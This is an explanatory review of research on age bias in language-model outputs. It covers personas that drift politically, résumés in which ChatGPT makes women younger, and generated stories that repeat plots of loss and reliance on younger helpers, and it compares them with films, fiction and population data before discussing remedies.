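| Free description | Whatever the model chose to write about the person |

The researchers used six openly available models to write about a million personas, and had models answer questions as those personas. When they simulated the 2024 presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, the personas with only census details came closest to the real result. The more detail the model had added, the further left the votes moved, and with free-form descriptions the Democrats won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed a similar drift, though their results were probably in the training data.

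Opinions on other subjects also changed as the models added more to the personas. The personas increasingly preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper conventional one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. A carmaker that relied on them could overestimate how many customers would pay extra for a greener car. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to compare with on these questions, so they could not measure how wrong the final answers were. The direction can also depend on the model. Yi-34B, which they tested separately, leaned strongly to the right.

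The ages came from the census in every version, so a shortage of older people can't explain the drift. Any correction for age, such as the extra weight for the bank's older residents, would not remove the drift. The main results combine all ages, so they don't show whether personas aged 75 drifted as far as those aged 25. If they did, the survey would include the right number of older people but misrepresent their opinions.

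The tone of the profiles may be part of the cause. Li and colleagues used software to score how positive the wording was, and the free descriptions scored highest. In a word cloud of the free descriptions of people in Florida, where more common words appear larger, "love", "proud", "family" and "community" stood out, and words for hardship were missing. This is weak evidence that the descriptions leave out hardship, since people can have many different troubles and each word for them may be too rare to appear.

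Cheerful profiles would still be a particular problem for a test with older users. Many people of 80 have lost a partner or live with poor health or on a small pension, and the designer of a benefits website needs to know about these things. Loss was one of the main themes in the older-adult stories, probably because a story needs a problem, whereas a profile can just list someone's good points.

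### Younger women and experienced men

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations, using typical male or female names. According to Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, ChatGPT gave the women work histories that made them younger and less experienced than the men. When the researchers then asked ChatGPT to rate the résumés, it rated older men highest.

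The résumés for women and men started from the same information, so the different names led ChatGPT to invent different careers. This difference doesn't seem to reflect the real workforce. Stanford University reports that women live longer than men and that there is no evidence of a general age gap in employment.

Suppose ChatGPT writes a résumé for Susan, a 34-year-old accountant with nine years of experience, and another for John, a 39-year-old accountant with fourteen. It then rates John higher because of his extra five years. An employer who saw only the résumés would also have a fair reason to prefer John, but ChatGPT made those years up. Its rating could follow sensible rules and still reproduce a bias it introduced when it wrote the résumés.

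Stanford University reports the direction of the age gap between women and men but not its size. A gap of five years could decide who gets an interview, but a gap too small to matter to anyone could still be statistically significant. If half of the résumés were for women and ages typically varied by about five years from the average, a gap of just six weeks would be significant.

In GPT-4's personas of people with addictions, the men had a mean age of 37.7 and the women 35.5, a gap that Salminen and colleagues considered too small to matter in practice. Jobs may explain some of it, since GPT-4 more often made men construction workers and women baristas, and a model might well make baristas younger. Jobs don't explain the age gap in the résumés, because the researchers compared women and men applying for the same kind of work.

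Language models tend to describe a person of about 30 when nothing in the prompt calls for experience, but ChatGPT's high ratings for older men suggest that models don't always prefer the young. Age can be an advantage when models judge job applicants, at least for men. This resembles the GPT-3.5 answers in which the older of two people was a lawyer or a manager. Stanford University doesn't give the applicants' ages, though, so the "older" men may be about 45 rather than 60 or more.

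According to Stanford University, the results suggest that software for screening applicants may favour older men and put older women and younger applicants at a disadvantage. Testing for a separate penalty for being both old and female requires the average ratings for four groups. Suppose younger women average 6 out of 10, younger men 7 and older men 8. If older women average 7, both sexes gain one point with age, and women are rated one point below men in both age groups. If older women average only 6, men alone gain a point with age, an effect of combining age and gender that looking at each separately would miss.

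The study also tested ChatGPT on people that ChatGPT had invented. A real 58-year-old applicant would supply her own work history, leaving ChatGPT less room to make her younger. Researchers could separately test whether ChatGPT would rate her fairly by giving it the same résumé several times, changing only the name or the dates that reveal her age.

Besides the résumés, the researchers analysed more than 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. They found that women looked younger than men, particularly in high-status and well-paid occupations. People put most of that material online, so the stereotype of the experienced professional as an older man didn't begin with ChatGPT, though a tool that writes and rates résumés could spread it further.

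### Comparing invented workers with real ones

Whether "about 30" is too young for a persona depends on the comparison. For personas with jobs, government figures on who works in each occupation provide a good standard. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used such figures to check the race and gender of more than 1.5 million personas in 41 occupations. The same method would work for age.

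Researchers asked versions of GPT-4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral to "Generate a profile for" a particular worker in the United States. They made every request separately, so that a model couldn't balance one profile against the last, and compared the results with data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The models made almost all housekeepers Hispanic and generated almost no Black workers in many occupations.

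Van der Linden and colleagues distinguished two kinds of error. A model may show too few members of a group in nearly every job, which they call a systematic shift. It may also exaggerate real differences between jobs, so that an occupation with many women becomes one with hardly any men. They measured both by fitting a curve that predicts a group's share in the model's profiles from its share in real life. The height of the curve shows the shift, and its steepness shows the exaggeration.

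For an age audit, the group could be workers aged 55 or over. The figures below are invented to show what each error would look like.

| Share of workers aged 55 or over | Software developers | Bus drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Real workforce | 15% | 40% |
| Model with a systematic shift | 2% | 8% |
| Model that exaggerates differences | 3% | 70% |

A model with a systematic shift would make almost everyone young, while one that exaggerates would include plenty of older people, but only in jobs it associates with them. The average age across all personas could hide this exaggeration, because too few older programmers and too many older bus drivers would partly cancel out. Distinguishing a shift from exaggeration would also help to interpret the stories, where Gemini's older protagonists were mostly in two of the five areas of life.

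Much of the material for such an audit already exists, because the prompt van der Linden and colleagues used asked for an age in every profile. The occupations include biologist, engineer and nurse practitioner, so the ages would also show how old a model makes a scientist or a medical professional when the prompt names only the job. Their analysis could be repeated for men and women separately, to check whether the age gap in ChatGPT's résumés also appears in other models and how large it is in years.

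A model that matched the ages of the workforce wouldn't be fair in every sense. Van der Linden and colleagues treat the labour statistics as a description, not an ideal. If employers already push out people over 55, an accurate model would reproduce the result. The statistics also leave out retired people, so they aren't a standard for the ages of bank customers, voters or card players.

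## How the portrayals compare with human writing and real lives, and what may cause them

Comparing a model's stories with human writing is a separate test from comparing them with real lives, and a model could pass one and fail the other. Suppose a model writes about a 72-year-old widower whose grandson teaches him to bank online. If human writers tell this story just as often, the model has passed on a stereotype without making it worse. The story is at least true to life if most widowers that age learn online banking from their grandsons.

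Sojib and colleagues compared the models' stories only with one another and collected no stories written by people. Comparisons with human writing and real lives therefore have to rely on studies that other researchers did for other reasons.

### Stories from a Finnish nursing home

*Identifying and Addressing Implicit Ageism in the Co-Design of Services* (Comincioli, Hakoköngäs and Masoodian, 2022) describes work between 2019 and 2021 on a new service for the residents of a nursing home in Finland. The design team collected invented stories from 31 people to bring out assumptions about old age that might limit the design. They hoped stories would work better than a questionnaire alone, because people could see what the questionnaire was for, and more than one participant had asked whether to answer it "honestly".

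Each participant worked separately and imagined someone going through a life-changing experience. They chose a protagonist from picture cards showing six men and six women of various ages. They then picked cards for the change, its effects and the character's feelings, and finally retold the whole story. Comincioli and colleagues considered the theme neutral because the change could be a new business as easily as a serious illness.

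Of the 31 stories, 26 had an older protagonist, and the researchers found ageist stereotypes in all 26. In 21 stories, the character faced a physical or mental problem and then had to find new meaning in life. Typical changes were retirement, loneliness and the diagnosis of a memory disorder. Only one of the 26 centered on travel, new friends or learning something new. Most of the stories still ended well, with the character settling into a new home or finding some balance. None treated older people as a burden on society.

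The generated stories have much the same mixture of loss, adjustment and happy endings, so people evidently imagine old age this way without a language model's help. But the figure of 26 out of 31 is a poor guide to how often people write about older characters. The storytellers were working on a service for nursing-home residents and had just rated the 13 statements about older people in the Ambivalent Ageism Scale, so many would naturally think of an old person, and of illness. The topic of a life-changing experience is also more likely to lead to a story about a crisis than "online banking" is.

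The storytellers weren't typical either. They were 29 to 57 years old, because the pandemic kept the residents from taking part. Excluding the residents, the design team described in the article has only 21 members, so it is unclear who the other ten storytellers were.

The figure of 26 out of 26 also depends on a broad definition of stereotypes. The researchers' list included physical frailty, cognitive frailty and the idea that older people are all alike, so a story about almost any illness would probably count. Even the story about travel counted. Because every human story counted, this measure can't show whether a model's stories are better or worse.

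A fairer comparison would give people and models the same prompt, as Finkley and colleagues did with talking animals. Nobody appears to have asked people for "a 500 word story about online banking for a person" and recorded the main character's age.

### Magazines, novels and films

Ng searched 1.1 billion words of published British and American writing for "elderly", the most common label for older people, and collected the words that appeared most often within four words of it. Two gerontology researchers rated those words, and negative ones outnumbered positive and neutral ones by six to one. "Frail" and "infirm" topped the British list, and "hoarders" topped the American one.

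The generated stories look kind next to this, but so does human fiction. On a scale from 1 (very positive) to 5 (very negative), the words near "elderly" averaged 4.80 in magazines, 4.60 in speech, 4.35 in newspapers and 3.00, the midpoint, in fiction. A generated story could therefore be kinder than a magazine article without being kinder than an ordinary novel.

Ng accepts that "elderly" has negative connotations and so tends to appear alongside negative words. The search also misses most fictional characters, because a novelist writing about a 72-year-old woman will usually call her by name.

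In *Shuffling Softly, Sighing Deeply*, Geybels (2023) studied individual characters instead, using software to pick out the verbs, adjectives and possessions that 41 Dutch books attach to older men and women. The books for adults featured older characters most often, and they also showed more illness, failing bodies and small social circles than the books for younger readers. The children's books hardly linked old age with death.

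In the word lists in *Shuffling Softly, Sighing Deeply*, older men in the adult books have frail legs, a hunched back and a dead wife, while older women faint and feel lonely but also write in secret. Human novelists, then, also give older characters plenty of loss. The sample of novelists is small, though, because only six authors wrote the 41 books, and Joke van Leeuwen wrote 17 of them.

Films provide better counts of how often older characters appear. In *It's a Man's (Celluloid) World*, Lauzen (2026) recorded the ages of more than 1,900 characters in the 100 top-grossing American films of 2025. The table shows the major characters, who appear in more than one scene and matter to the plot. The figures for all major characters are averages of Lauzen's results for women and men, weighted by their shares of the roles (36% and 64%).

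| | Under 40 | 40 to 59 | 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated protagonists, age-unspecified prompt | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| Major female film characters | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| Major male film characters | 41% | 51% | 8% |
| All major film characters | 53% | 41% | 6% |

Hollywood films and generated stories have about the same small share of characters aged 60 or over. However, people in their forties and fifties make up 41% of major film characters and only 6% of the generated protagonists.

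Comparing major characters with protagonists may explain part of the difference, but figures for leading roles suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. According to the Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Hollywood Moves from Leading to Falling Behind on Gender Equality*, 24 of the top 100 films of 2025 had a white man aged 45 or over as a lead or co-lead. Six had a man of that age from an underrepresented racial or ethnic group, and four had a woman of that age. Some films may belong to more than one of these groups, so between 24 and 34 films had a lead or co-lead aged 45 or over. Even if every generated protagonist in midlife were at least 45, only about 14% of the generated protagonists would be that old.

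Age affects women in films much more than men. Lauzen found that 32% of major female characters were in their thirties and only 15% in their forties, while among male characters the share rose from 22% to 29%. In Britain, the Centre for Ageing Better's *Men named Chris or talking animals more likely to be star* (2026) reports that five of the 300 most successful films of 2023 to 2025 had a woman over 60 in the lead, while six had a lead actor called Chris. The Centre, a charity that campaigns against ageism, counted the ages of actors, which can differ from those of their characters, especially in cartoons.

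The film industry would be a low standard for language models to match. In the Centre's survey of 4,000 British adults, 33% said too few films had a woman over 60 in the lead, and 3% said too many did. Studios can argue that they need famous actors to sell tickets, but that doesn't justify making the hero of a 500-word story about debt 29 years old.

### The population as a standard

Nearly half of British adults are 50 or over, according to the Centre for Ageing Better. When the prompt gave no age, only 8% to 14% of the protagonists were that old, depending on how many of the middle-aged ones were in their fifties.

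Films also fall short, though by less. An earlier study for the Centre covered nearly 50 popular films from 2010 to 2022 and found that one in three speaking characters was 50 or over. Lauzen's figures for American films in 2025 put the share at about 19%. Films therefore don't provide a single standard, since the share depends on the country, the years and the films chosen.

The ages of fictional characters don't have to match those of the population. School stories usually have young heroes, and a writer may find young people more interesting. The population is a more reasonable standard for stories about rising prices, transport or community events, because those subjects don't favour any age group. Personas meant to represent a whole population need to match it much more closely.

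### When old age really is different

Data on the population's ages can't show how an older character should live. One might defend the models' portrayals by saying that older people do face more loss, are more often retired and have more trouble with new devices.

This defence has considerable merit. The older protagonists have typically had about 50 more years than the younger ones in which to lose a partner, finish a career and see their children move away. A woman of 72 probably first banked at a counter, which a 23-year-old may never have needed to do. Small text also gets harder to read with age. Comincioli and colleagues strongly criticise stereotypes of ageing, but they also cite the WHO's view that ageing is a biological fact and say that designers shouldn't ignore it. Sojib and colleagues likewise describe adapting to change and drawing on the past as legitimate experiences of later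 life. If a model gave its older characters none of these troubles, its stories would leave out people who do have them, such as lonely widows.

The defence is also stronger for stories than for the questions in a bias test. A model's guess about which of two people forgot a meeting may be wrong, but a story can't be wrong to make an invented man a widower, because the writer decides what is true about him. Almost any of these stories is defensible on its own.

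The facts don't support every theme equally, however. Bereavement and retirement become more common with age, but skill with technology depends partly on when a person grew up, so the skills of a typical 72-year-old change over time. Someone who is 72 in 2026 was about 40 when the web began to reach ordinary homes, and may have used a computer at work for 20 years or more. The man whose finger hovers nervously over a touchscreen might be more typical of people who were 72 two decades ago.

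It is even less certain that older people are lonelier than the young. Many have lost a partner, but a widow with neighbours she has known for 40 years may see more people in a week than a 23-year-old who has just moved to a new city. Comparing their loneliness would require surveys in which every age group answers the same question.

Even a realistic plot can mislead readers if nearly every story repeats it. Suppose 60% of people aged 72 ask someone younger for help with a new phone. If a hundred stories matched real life, 60 would include a younger helper, and in the other 40 the character would set up the phone alone, ask a friend or leave it unused. If a model picks the most likely plot every time, all hundred will include a younger helper. Each story would be realistic, but someone who read all of them might conclude that 72-year-olds can't set up a phone on their own.

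The same habit would leave out anything true of only a minority. If 30% of people aged 72 still worked, a model that always wrote about the majority would never show a 72-year-old at work. Checking each story for accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because every retired character would be plausible.

This reply depends on the stories being repetitive, and the evidence for that varies. A younger helper appears in only 55% of the older-adult stories, and there are no figures on how often real people of 72 get such help. Both the defence and the reply also depend on how often the stories feature widowhood and loneliness, but nobody has published those counts. The characters' names support the reply much more strongly.

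### Sixty-four Arthurs

Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur, in stories that ranged from debt repayment to making friends. Real life can't explain this, because a much smaller share of older people are named Arthur.

Gemini also gave the name Arthur to younger characters. Sojib and colleagues report that when the prompt gave no age, 21 of its 66 protagonists were called Arthur. Only 15 protagonists were 60 or over, so at least six of the Arthurs were under 60. Still, the name was three times as common when the prompt asked for an older adult.

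The name also suggests that nearly all of Gemini's older protagonists were men, although women live longer on average. American films have a similar imbalance. Men played about 86% of the major characters aged 60 or over, according to Lauzen's figures.

A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so a name with a 97% chance of being picked will appear in about 64 of 66 separate stories. A human author writing that many stories would surely not name the character Arthur in 64 of them.

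Models also repeat themselves when the prompt doesn't mention old age, as with gpt-4o-mini's small-town stories and GPT-4's near-identical personas. A preference for the most typical answer might also explain why middle-aged protagonists are missing. In the films Lauzen studied, about 26% of major characters are in their thirties and 24% in their forties. A writer who always chose the most common decade would put every character in their thirties, even though the films have almost as many characters in their forties.

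Models may do this more to some groups than to others. Sojib and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee, Montgomery and Lai, which found that language models portray socially subordinate groups as more alike than dominant ones, and that people show a similar bias. The study compared groups by race and gender, so it doesn't show that the same is true of age.

Sojib and colleagues don't say whether repeated stories resembled one another more when the characters were older. As a first test, they could use their existing embeddings to check whether a model's three older-adult stories on a topic are more alike than its three younger-adult stories. The recurring Arthurs show that Gemini repeats itself, but not that this habit causes the plots about loss, helpful grandchildren and trouble with touchscreens. Testing that would require changing how much randomness the model uses and seeing whether the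 plots change too.

### What the models learned from

The most obvious explanation is that models learned these portrayals from human text. Ng's word counts show how negative that text can be, and Ng suggests this is partly because bad events attract more coverage than good ones. A newspaper may report that an 80-year-old fell at home but not that another spent the day playing cards, so a model trained on newspapers would learn more about older people falling than about their ordinary days.

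Writers' habits may also explain why so many protagonists are young. *A Statistical Analysis of Editorial Influence and Author–Character Similarities*, by Milkman, Carmona and Gleason, examined 442 stories that the *New Yorker* published between 1992 and 2001. The writers' average age was almost 50. In 88% of the stories, the protagonist was in the same ten-year age group as the writer or a younger one. Slightly more than a fifth were in the same group, so about two-thirds were in a younger one.

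Writers can remember being 30 but have to imagine being 80. If most fiction follows this pattern, even older authors add mainly younger characters to the text models learn from. Milkman and colleagues warn that the result may be a coincidence, since most Americans were under 50. The stories also come from only one magazine.

Editors also seem to influence characters' ages. The proportion of protagonists in their twenties rose significantly after Bill Buford took over the *New Yorker*'s fiction department in 1995. Milkman and colleagues couldn't tell whether Buford preferred such stories or writers sent different ones because he was in charge. In either case, the ages of characters in published fiction partly reflect who selects it, and companies also select the text used to train language models.

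Human writing can't easily explain the lack of midlife protagonists in models' stories. If the text that models learn from resembled American films, it would contain few old characters but plenty in their forties and fifties. The lack would then need a second cause, such as models' habit of giving the most typical answer. Sojib and colleagues mention biased training text as a possible source of stereotypes but don't test this. Testing it properly would mean counting the characters of each age in a model's training text, or training two small models on the same text with the characters' ages changed in one copy.

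### Polite wording, old assumptions

After training a model on a large body of text, companies usually train it further to give helpful and inoffensive answers. People who rate its answers will probably mark down a story that calls an old man a burden, but they have less reason to object to one in which a loving daughter makes all his decisions. This further training could therefore remove hostile ageism and leave benevolent ageism in place.

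The pattern fits a study by Chen and colleagues, which found less hostile ageism in models than in people but similar levels of benevolent ageism. The workshop in Finland is a reason for caution, though, because the people there also told stories with no open hostility, without being trained as a language model is. People who care about older adults, or who know that a researcher is recording them, may avoid hostile remarks anyway. Much of the text a model learns from may be polite for similar reasons.

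Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing a model before and after the extra training. They could do this without a company's cooperation, because Meta publishes Llama 3.1 in both forms. The earlier version doesn't follow instructions well, so they would probably have to give it the opening sentence of a story to continue. If its stories showed more contempt for older people than the later version's but included just as many helpless grandfathers, that would be good evidence for this explanation. Sojib and colleagues used only the later version.

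### The wording of the prompt

The fourth possible cause is the request itself, which may suggest an older reader or make age the point of the story.

The prompt is the only cause that researchers have tested for age by experiment, and they mostly used questions rather than stories or personas. Experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Blandfort and colleagues showed that changing the prompt's layout or adding one remark can change how a model treats age, at least when it has to pick an answer from a list.

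Sojib and colleagues showed that naming an age group in a story prompt changes the protagonist, but they didn't try different ways of naming it. If a researcher asked for a story about a bad-tempered retired bus driver who banks online, and the model still wrote that he needed his grandson's help to log in, the wording of the original prompt would be a much less likely explanation for such portrayals.

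## Effects on readers and ways to widen the portrayals

No published experiment appears to have given people generated stories about older characters and then measured their views of old age. Sojib and colleagues leave it to later research to study how readers of different ages interpret such stories. The concern about readers is therefore based on a psychological theory, health research unrelated to language models, and experiments with ageist statements.

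### Applying a stereotype to oneself

Stereotype embodiment theory, which the psychologist Becca Levy set out in a 2009 article, holds that people absorb ideas about old age early in life and later apply them to themselves. A seven-year-old girl who keeps hearing about grandparents baffled by their phones has little reason to question the idea, because it is about other people. At 70 she finds a new phone confusing, as she might have at 30, but now she can blame her age. If she hands the phone to her son and stops trying, she gets less practice and comes to fit the stereotype a little more closely.

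Most people who hold a stereotype about another race or sex will never belong to that group, but people who hold stereotypes about old age will usually grow old themselves. Stereotypes in generated stories could therefore affect how readers later see themselves. This is hard to test, because a bedtime story told today might not affect how a child sees her own old age for another sixty years.

Research links people's views of their own ageing with their health and mental abilities. Bisconti, Sublett and Chasteen (2020), in *Benevolent Ageism*, cite earlier studies by Levy, Chasteen and others for the claim that negative views lead to worse health and cognition. The direction of cause is hard to establish, because failing health can also make people's views of ageing more negative.

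Kindly, or "benevolent", ageism may matter here too. In a survey of 150 people aged 65 and over, Sublett and Bisconti (2019) found that benevolent ageism predicted depression even after they took hostile ageism into account. Among men, benevolent ageism predicted how well they felt able to manage their surroundings, while among women, hostile ageism predicted both this and depression. The study used a snowball sample, in which participants recruit others they know, so the group may not be typical. Depressed people may also notice condescension more, or receive more unwanted help.

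None of this evidence comes from generated stories. It would apply to them only if they changed what readers believe about old age, and if those beliefs lasted until readers applied them to themselves. Readers also learn about old age from relatives, films and advertisements, so any effect of generated stories might be small by comparison.

### Ageist statements from a chatbot

In a 2025 article in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, Chen and colleagues studied whether language models can influence beliefs about older people, using statements rather than fiction. They found less hostile ageism in models but a similar level of benevolent ageism. According to Sojib and colleagues' summary, they also found that ageist statements attributed to AI potentially had a stronger influence on people's attitudes.

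*Age-Related Value Orientations in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and Song, 2024), an earlier conference abstract by three of the five researchers, seems to describe the same project in more detail. The researchers compared human participants with six models released by the end of 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2, and two Mistral models. The models were less hostile than the participants in their beliefs about what older people are like and about how older people ought to behave. One belief of the second kind is that older people should make way for the young.

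The models also rated older people high on both warmth and competence. This seems to conflict with GPT-4o's personality descriptions, in which competence scores fell after 60, but those scores partly measured drive. The tasks also differed, and a model may rate older people as competent when a researcher asks but still write a story in which a grandson has to rescue his grandparent.

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 80 younger adults to discuss ageing with either a language model or a person. In both groups, the discussion partner presented prepared material that expressed benevolent ageism and the belief that older people are highly competent. The researchers measured attitudes with warmth and competence ratings and the Ambivalent Ageism Scale. They measured helping with a test of how people divide resources between themselves and someone else, and with a game in which players can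 punish someone for treating another player unfairly. The language model influenced both attitudes and helping more than the human partner did.

The abstract gives no effect sizes. If the two groups had 40 people each, a difference would have to be at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Differences found in small experiments also tend to be overestimates, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

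It is also unclear how much of the influence was harmful. The material combined a patronizing belief with a flattering one, so a participant who became more generous towards older people might have become kinder, more condescending, or both. The title of the 2025 article says only that benevolent ageism from language models "could reinforce ageism in humans".

Fiction might affect readers more or less than statements do. Readers can disagree with a statement that older people need protection. A story about a daughter who renovates her father's house contains no claim about other fathers, so readers have nothing to dispute, but they may also learn nothing general from it. If readers don't know that a model wrote the story, any extra influence of the AI label would disappear. The experiment can't show whether such messages change how older people see themselves, because all 80 participants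 were younger adults.

### Stating an age

The simplest way to get older characters is to ask for them. If a user requests a story about debt with a 58-year-old protagonist, the model will almost certainly write one. A company could do the same for every user by drawing an age at random from census figures and adding it to the request. Specifying an exact age would also bring back characters in their forties and fifties. Asking for "an older adult" doesn't do this, since most of the resulting protagonists were at least 70.

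This remedy would change the characters' ages, but perhaps not the plots. When the prompt gave no age, about 8 in every 100 protagonists were 60 or over. If younger characters help them as often as they do in the older-adult stories (55%), a reader of those 100 stories would see about four older protagonists helped by someone younger. If the number of older protagonists rose to 25 and the plots stayed the same, the reader would see about 14. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with personas, whose opinions still drifted even when census data supplied the right ages.

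An age in the prompt can also lead a model to perform that age. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) tested how models respond in social situations where one person has more power than the other. In one of them, Alex, who is new to social media, asks Blake to check a sensitive post before it goes online. When a model answered as an old person speaking to a young one, its replies included "honey", "kid" and "my dear" and were more condescending than its replies without ages. These examples come from the three situations where the meaning of the replies changed most, so they show what can happen but not how often.

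### Describing the person less directly

Prompt writers can also change how they tell the model who a persona is. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested nine kinds of prompt on five openly available models. They told the model to be the person, told it to think of the person, or presented the details as an interview. They identified the person's group with a plain description ("a Hispanic woman"), with labelled categories, or only with a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia").

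The models then wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender. To measure stereotyping, the researchers counted words that were significantly more common for a group than for white or male personas. They also measured how much the texts within each group differed in meaning, because writing nearly the same profile for every Hispanic woman is also stereotyping. Interviews and names produced fewer stereotypes than the other approaches. Larger models did not always do better, as OLMo 2 7B outperformed Llama 3.3 70B.

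Interviews and names also brought the personas' answers to survey questions closer to those of real people in the same groups, which suggests that even a hint as faint as "Ms. Garcia" had some effect. The answers might have improved in the same way, though, if the model had ignored the group and merely stopped producing a caricature.

Lutz and colleagues did not test age. Of their two successful methods, the interview would be easier to adapt, because it could include a question about age and the answer "72". Names would be harder to use, because a surname doesn't indicate age and an old-fashioned first name, which often does, might cue the usual plot in a model that calls nearly all its older protagonists Arthur. A detail such as "qualified as an electrician in 1979" might work better, because it shows that the character is old and gives the story another subject.

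Lutz and colleagues argue that models shouldn't distinguish people's self-descriptions solely by race or gender. That target would also have to change for age, because people of 72 mention retirement more than people of 23 do. A method that removed every such difference would leave out older characters' pasts.

### Happier stories with the same plot

Sojib and colleagues warn that adding older characters, or portraying them more positively, may not give those characters a wider range of experiences. Suppose a 74-year-old widower's pension runs short, and his granddaughter notices, picks a savings app and sets it up. In a sad version he ends the story alone, and in a cheerful one he ends it at a party he can now afford. The granddaughter makes every decision in both versions. The stories about older adults often ended well already, so a developer who asked for happier endings would change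 little.

More praise could strengthen the stereotype if it treats an older character's ambition as surprising, as in "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change". A filter that blocks the phrase "despite her age" would remove that sentence but leave the rest of her story unchanged. According to Stanford University, the résumé study's researchers criticize companies for relying too much on simple filters like this.

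### Checking many stories about one activity

Sojib and colleagues suggest that developers generate several stories about the same activity and check whether older protagonists keep meeting the same difficulties. Developers would also check whether these characters make decisions, form relationships, learn new skills and pursue new opportunities. The study of 594 stories shows that this kind of check can reveal patterns that no single story would, but it didn't test whether developers can use the results to improve a model.

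Checking how often stories give an older character a younger helper requires a fair number of stories. If 11 of 20 stories have a younger helper, the true rate could plausibly be from about 33% to 77%. With 55 of 100, the range narrows to about 45% to 65%. The check also needs to record who made the important decisions and whether the older character agreed to them.

A language model could answer these questions cheaply, but it may miss some of the ageism. Researchers at UOC, a university in Catalonia, interviewed five popular chatbots using a script about imaginary situations and concluded that generative AI seems to have learned to be sensitive to sexism but not to ageism. This makes it more important to compare a model's answers with those of human readers.

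Developers could also turn the checklist into a formula. If they reward a model whenever an older protagonist pursues something new, it may learn to write that plot for every older character. That would be a new stereotype, and unkind to readers who are happy to be retired. It would be safer to use the checklist to measure how much the stories vary, without treating any single plot as correct.

Sojib and colleagues propose writing tools that let people explore different portrayals instead of getting similar characters and plots repeatedly. For a story about online banking, a tool might offer one version in which an older woman learns from a friend, another in which she spots a fraud, and a third in which she decides to keep using the branch. Users might still choose the familiar plot in which her grandson helps her.

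### Older people as judges

Whether a scene is judged condescending depends on who the judges are. In *Ageism against Older Adults*, younger adults rated ageist acts as more acceptable than older adults did, with averages of 2.77 and 2.34, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. A panel of students might therefore approve a story that older readers would object to, such as one in which a kind daughter takes over her parent's decisions.

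Raters' ageism can also affect how they judge a story's quality. In *Ageism in Storytelling* (Evans and Alea, 2025), 123 students rated real autobiographical stories. The more ageist students gave lower marks to older storytellers' stories, but not to younger storytellers' stories. If the same happens with generated fiction, a low rating for a story with an older narrator may partly reflect the rater's prejudice, and training a model on such ratings could pass that prejudice on.

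Dewan and colleagues recommend building tests with older adults and advocacy groups, and having older adults mark biased answers. They warn, however, that older people may have internalized the same stereotypes, as stereotype embodiment theory also predicts. For example, a woman of 80 who has come to believe she is too old for new phones may find a helpless grandmother in a story realistic.

To reduce this risk, Dewan and colleagues suggest first prompting raters to reflect on their own experience of ageing, health and technology. Before judging the story about the renovated house, for instance, a rater might recall a time when someone else made a decision about her home. Asking "Who decided to renovate?" before "Is this ageist?" would also help, because the first question depends less on the rater's attitudes. Raters will still disagree, since someone who is 62 and working may want different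 stories from someone who is 90 and living in care.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on older characters in generated stories. Lutz and colleagues provide the best evidence that changing the prompt can reduce stereotyping, but they studied other groups and shorter texts. Sojib and colleagues leave open whether any intervention can widen the portrayals without introducing new stereotypes.

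A first test could reuse their 22 topics and compare three prompts: the original older-adult prompt, one that adds an exact age, an occupation and a temperament, and one that asks for a protagonist who makes the main decisions. Researchers could count which characters help and which make decisions in the resulting stories. They could then randomly assign the different sets of stories to readers in their twenties and seventies, and measure the readers' attitudes before they read and again some weeks later. Generating the stories would cost little, and the main expense would be recruiting enough readers and getting them to come back.
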